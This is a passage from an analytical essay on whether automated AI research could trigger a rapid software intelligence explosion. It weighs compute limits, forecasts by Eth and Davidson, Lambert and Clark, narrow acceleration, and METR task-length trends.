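A shortage of compute could also make good methods harder to find. A new design might look mediocre in small experiments, or even do worse than the old one, and still be a huge improvement at full size. An AI researcher with a fixed budget could run only a few full-size tests and might reject the design.

But a fixed supply of chips can still be very large. If an AI found a design that improves results at the scale of today's largest training runs, its laboratory could use it immediately without adding chips. Scale-dependence therefore leaves room for one large jump on existing chips, but it makes a long series of jumps less likely because later methods might need larger runs than the laboratory could carry out. If the second step in the earlier example brought a twofold gain instead of a fourfold one, the laboratory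 could have a better model or a shorter run, but not both.

These numbers rely heavily on extrapolation. The largest model tested had 29 million parameters, and researchers have spent far more effort tuning transformers than LSTMs. The study also covers inventions only up to 2023, so it leaves out recent work on reinforcement learning. It didn't test different datasets either.

### What forecasters expect

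Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, make the most detailed case for a capability jump on existing chips. They argue that soon after AI can do everything a remote researcher at a laboratory does, it will be possible to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. Whether progress then keeps accelerating depends on whether the automated researchers improve faster than further improvements become harder to find.

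Eth and Davidson judge this by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the number of human researchers has grown. In image recognition, for example, the best algorithms in 2017 needed an eighteenth of the computing power that the best in 2012 needed to reach the same accuracy. They conclude that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which in their model means that progress speeds up. The first AI able to do all the research could then lead to dramatically better systems within months. They accept that experiments and training runs would slow this down, but expect better algorithms to shorten both.

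Headcount is a questionable measure of research effort, though, because researchers have also had more and more compute for experiments. If efficiency triples while the number of researchers doubles, the return to research is ln 3 / ln 2, or about 1.6, and progress accelerates. If total effort, including compute, also triples, the return is 1, which is the threshold for acceleration. Gundlach and colleagues' result would lower the return further, since it suggests that efficiency on a fixed set of chips has grown more slowly than the usual figures imply.

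Cunningham and colleagues found that acceleration probably wasn't yet self-sustaining in 2026. Their finding is compatible with Eth and Davidson's argument, which is about a laboratory where AI does all the research. The feedback could be too weak while people still do much of the work and become strong enough later.

How far progress would go is even less certain. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden ran simulations with a range of values for the initial speed-up, the return to research and the distance to the limits of software. They estimated about a 60% chance of more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten. To estimate the limits, they asked various people how much more efficient than the human brain AI could become. Replying to a reader, one of the two researchers called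 these estimates especially speculative and agreed it was fair to use a much wider range, which would make very dramatic explosions more probable.

Three years of progress in one is a lot to get from software alone. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more on the Epoch Capabilities Index than a model released at most 17 months earlier, a pace of at least 11 points a year. Three years at that pace is 33 points. With no extra training compute, and 6.5 points for each e-fold gain in efficiency, it would take

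e^(33/6.5) ≈ 160

so algorithms would have to become about 160 times as efficient within a year. The usual estimate for the past is threefold a year.

Hyperdimensional gives some possible figures for how much automated researchers might raise yearly efficiency gains. It starts from a claim by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that laboratories gain about fourfold in efficiency a year. With automation, this might become 40-fold if there were many easy gains that nobody had had time to look for, eightfold in a more modest case, or only 4.8-fold if people had already been finding most of them. Because gains multiply from year to year, even a 40-fold gain equals only about 2.7 years of progress at the old pace, and would add roughly 24 points in a year instead of 9.

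Lambert doesn't expect an explosion. He argues on Interconnects that one would require AI to keep improving itself, each improvement to lead to bigger ones, and the process not to lose efficiency. He thinks friction will prevent all three. Better infrastructure, for example, lets a laboratory run more experiments, but he treats this as a one-time gain. "The bottom of every sigmoid feels like an exponential," he writes, meaning that growth that later levels off looks explosive at first.

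Lambert also cites Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's argument that understanding intelligence gets harder the more people learn about it. The passage Lambert quotes also mentions a separate study that found patents per thousand people peaked between 1850 and 1900. The patent finding is weak evidence about AI, because patents per person don't measure how fast technology improves, and the number of AI researchers could grow much faster than any human population. Roughly linear progress could still be quick. Lambert expected 2026 to feel like a huge step and thought AI might soon be able to replace most remote workers.

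Anthropic describes three possible futures. AI might build its own successors. It might instead do most of the work under human direction, so that a company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Or the trend might stall, because good judgement may not come from more compute and data, or because the world can't supply enough chips and electricity. Anthropic considers a stall unlikely because no capability it can measure has started to level off. But Lambert's point about sigmoids applies here too, since a curve that is about to level off can look the same as one that isn't.

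Clark puts the chance of AI building its own successor at about 30% by the end of 2027 and more than 60% by the end of 2028. Those estimates imply roughly a 43% chance of it happening in 2028 if it hasn't happened by the end of 2027. He expects somebody to show it first with a smaller model, because frontier models cost so much and take so many people to build. If it hasn't happened by the end of 2028, he thinks that will reveal a basic flaw in current methods.

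One of Clark's examples suggests that AI agents still had a long way to go in the spring of 2026. In PostTrainBench, agents train small open models to do better on a set of tests. The best agents scored 25–28%, compared with 51% for the versions human teams had released. Clark also doesn't forecast how quickly a successor would arrive. An AI could be able to build one and still have to wait 22 months for the cluster.

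Other forecasters were more cautious. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR pilot study from August 2025, which asked about growth in effective compute, a measure that combines training compute with algorithmic efficiency. Experts gave a median 20% chance that this growth would become three times as fast by 2029, and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predictions) gave 8%. Those forecasts predate most of the progress in coding agents.

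### Fast in AI research, slow elsewhere

AI could get much better at improving algorithms without getting better at most other work. Cunningham and colleagues call this a narrow acceleration. AI that is better at AI research speeds up further AI research, even if it is no better at running a hospital.

Suppose algorithmic efficiency doubles in six months, then in three, then in one and a half. If these doublings raise a score for general office work by 8, 4 and 1 points, the score grows by 1.3 points a month during the first two doublings and by 0.7 during the third. AI research would be accelerating while progress on office work slowed. Progress on office work would accelerate too only if the points gained per doubling shrank more slowly than the time each doubling takes.

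Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to speed up progress on narrow problems first, since computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems and a laboratory can check the results easily. They think AI might solve old problems in mathematics and find new materials through computational chemistry while progress in messier fields stayed slow. But those fields could speed up too if an AI that was only trying to raise a benchmark score discovered how to learn from very few examples, which would help it with almost any job.

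*Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* (2025) argues that progress in AI research will be fairly steady because every serious laboratory is trying to automate it above all. Other jobs will get less attention until AI research is automated, and then the laboratories will turn to them quickly. For a year or two, public models might do much less outside AI research than they could with the right training. Once they get that training, people in other jobs, such as teachers, could see a sudden jump in what the models can do.

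That is plausible for work with plenty of existing data. For many jobs, though, a laboratory would first have to collect new data, so automation would take months for each job even if the laboratory worked on many at once. Laboratories also haven't waited, since OpenAI was already paying former bankers to build financial models in 2025. However, the essay does allow for automating other work to earn money.

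Some delays would remain even if AI could do every job. As Anthropic points out, more intelligence wouldn't let people find out early what a drug does over decades of use, or hold an election before the constitution allows it. AI might help to design and run better drug trials, but people would still have to take the drug for decades to show its long-term effects.

### The pace so far

AI progress has sped up, but the published measurements don't yet show the sort of jump Eth and Davidson describe. METR measures the length, in human working time, of the software tasks that an AI model can complete half the time. According to Anthropic, this length used to double about every seven months and now doubles roughly every four. Clark's figures fit that change. The length rose tenfold, from 4 to 40 minutes, in the 21 months between GPT-4 and o1, and then ninefold, to about 6 hours, in the 12 months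 up to GPT-5.2.

Cutting the doubling time from seven months to four makes progress 1.75 times as fast. In October 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before, a similar speed-up, though from a different kind of study. If progress fed on itself strongly enough, the doubling time would keep falling. It is hard to tell whether that has happened, because METR could say only that Mythos Preview managed "at least" 16 hours, near the limit of what its tasks could measure.

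Agents perform less impressively on real work than on METR's tasks. OpenAI's agents still needed human help with more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully, and in November no model met Epoch AI's standard for an employee. Agents can evidently finish long, well-defined tasks but still need people for shorter, less clearly defined ones.

Even good measurements might not reveal an acceleration early on. If the task length doubles every four months, it takes about 13 months to go from 16 hours to 160, roughly a month of full-time work. If each doubling instead takes three-quarters as long as the one before, it takes about 10 months. A gap of three months would be easy to put down to chance or to the timing of releases. But if the doublings kept getting shorter at that rate, they would all come within

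4 / (1 − 0.75) = 16 months

No real process can keep doubling forever, and the time needed for testing or training would stop this one. Still, most of the difference between steady progress and a jump would appear in the last few months.
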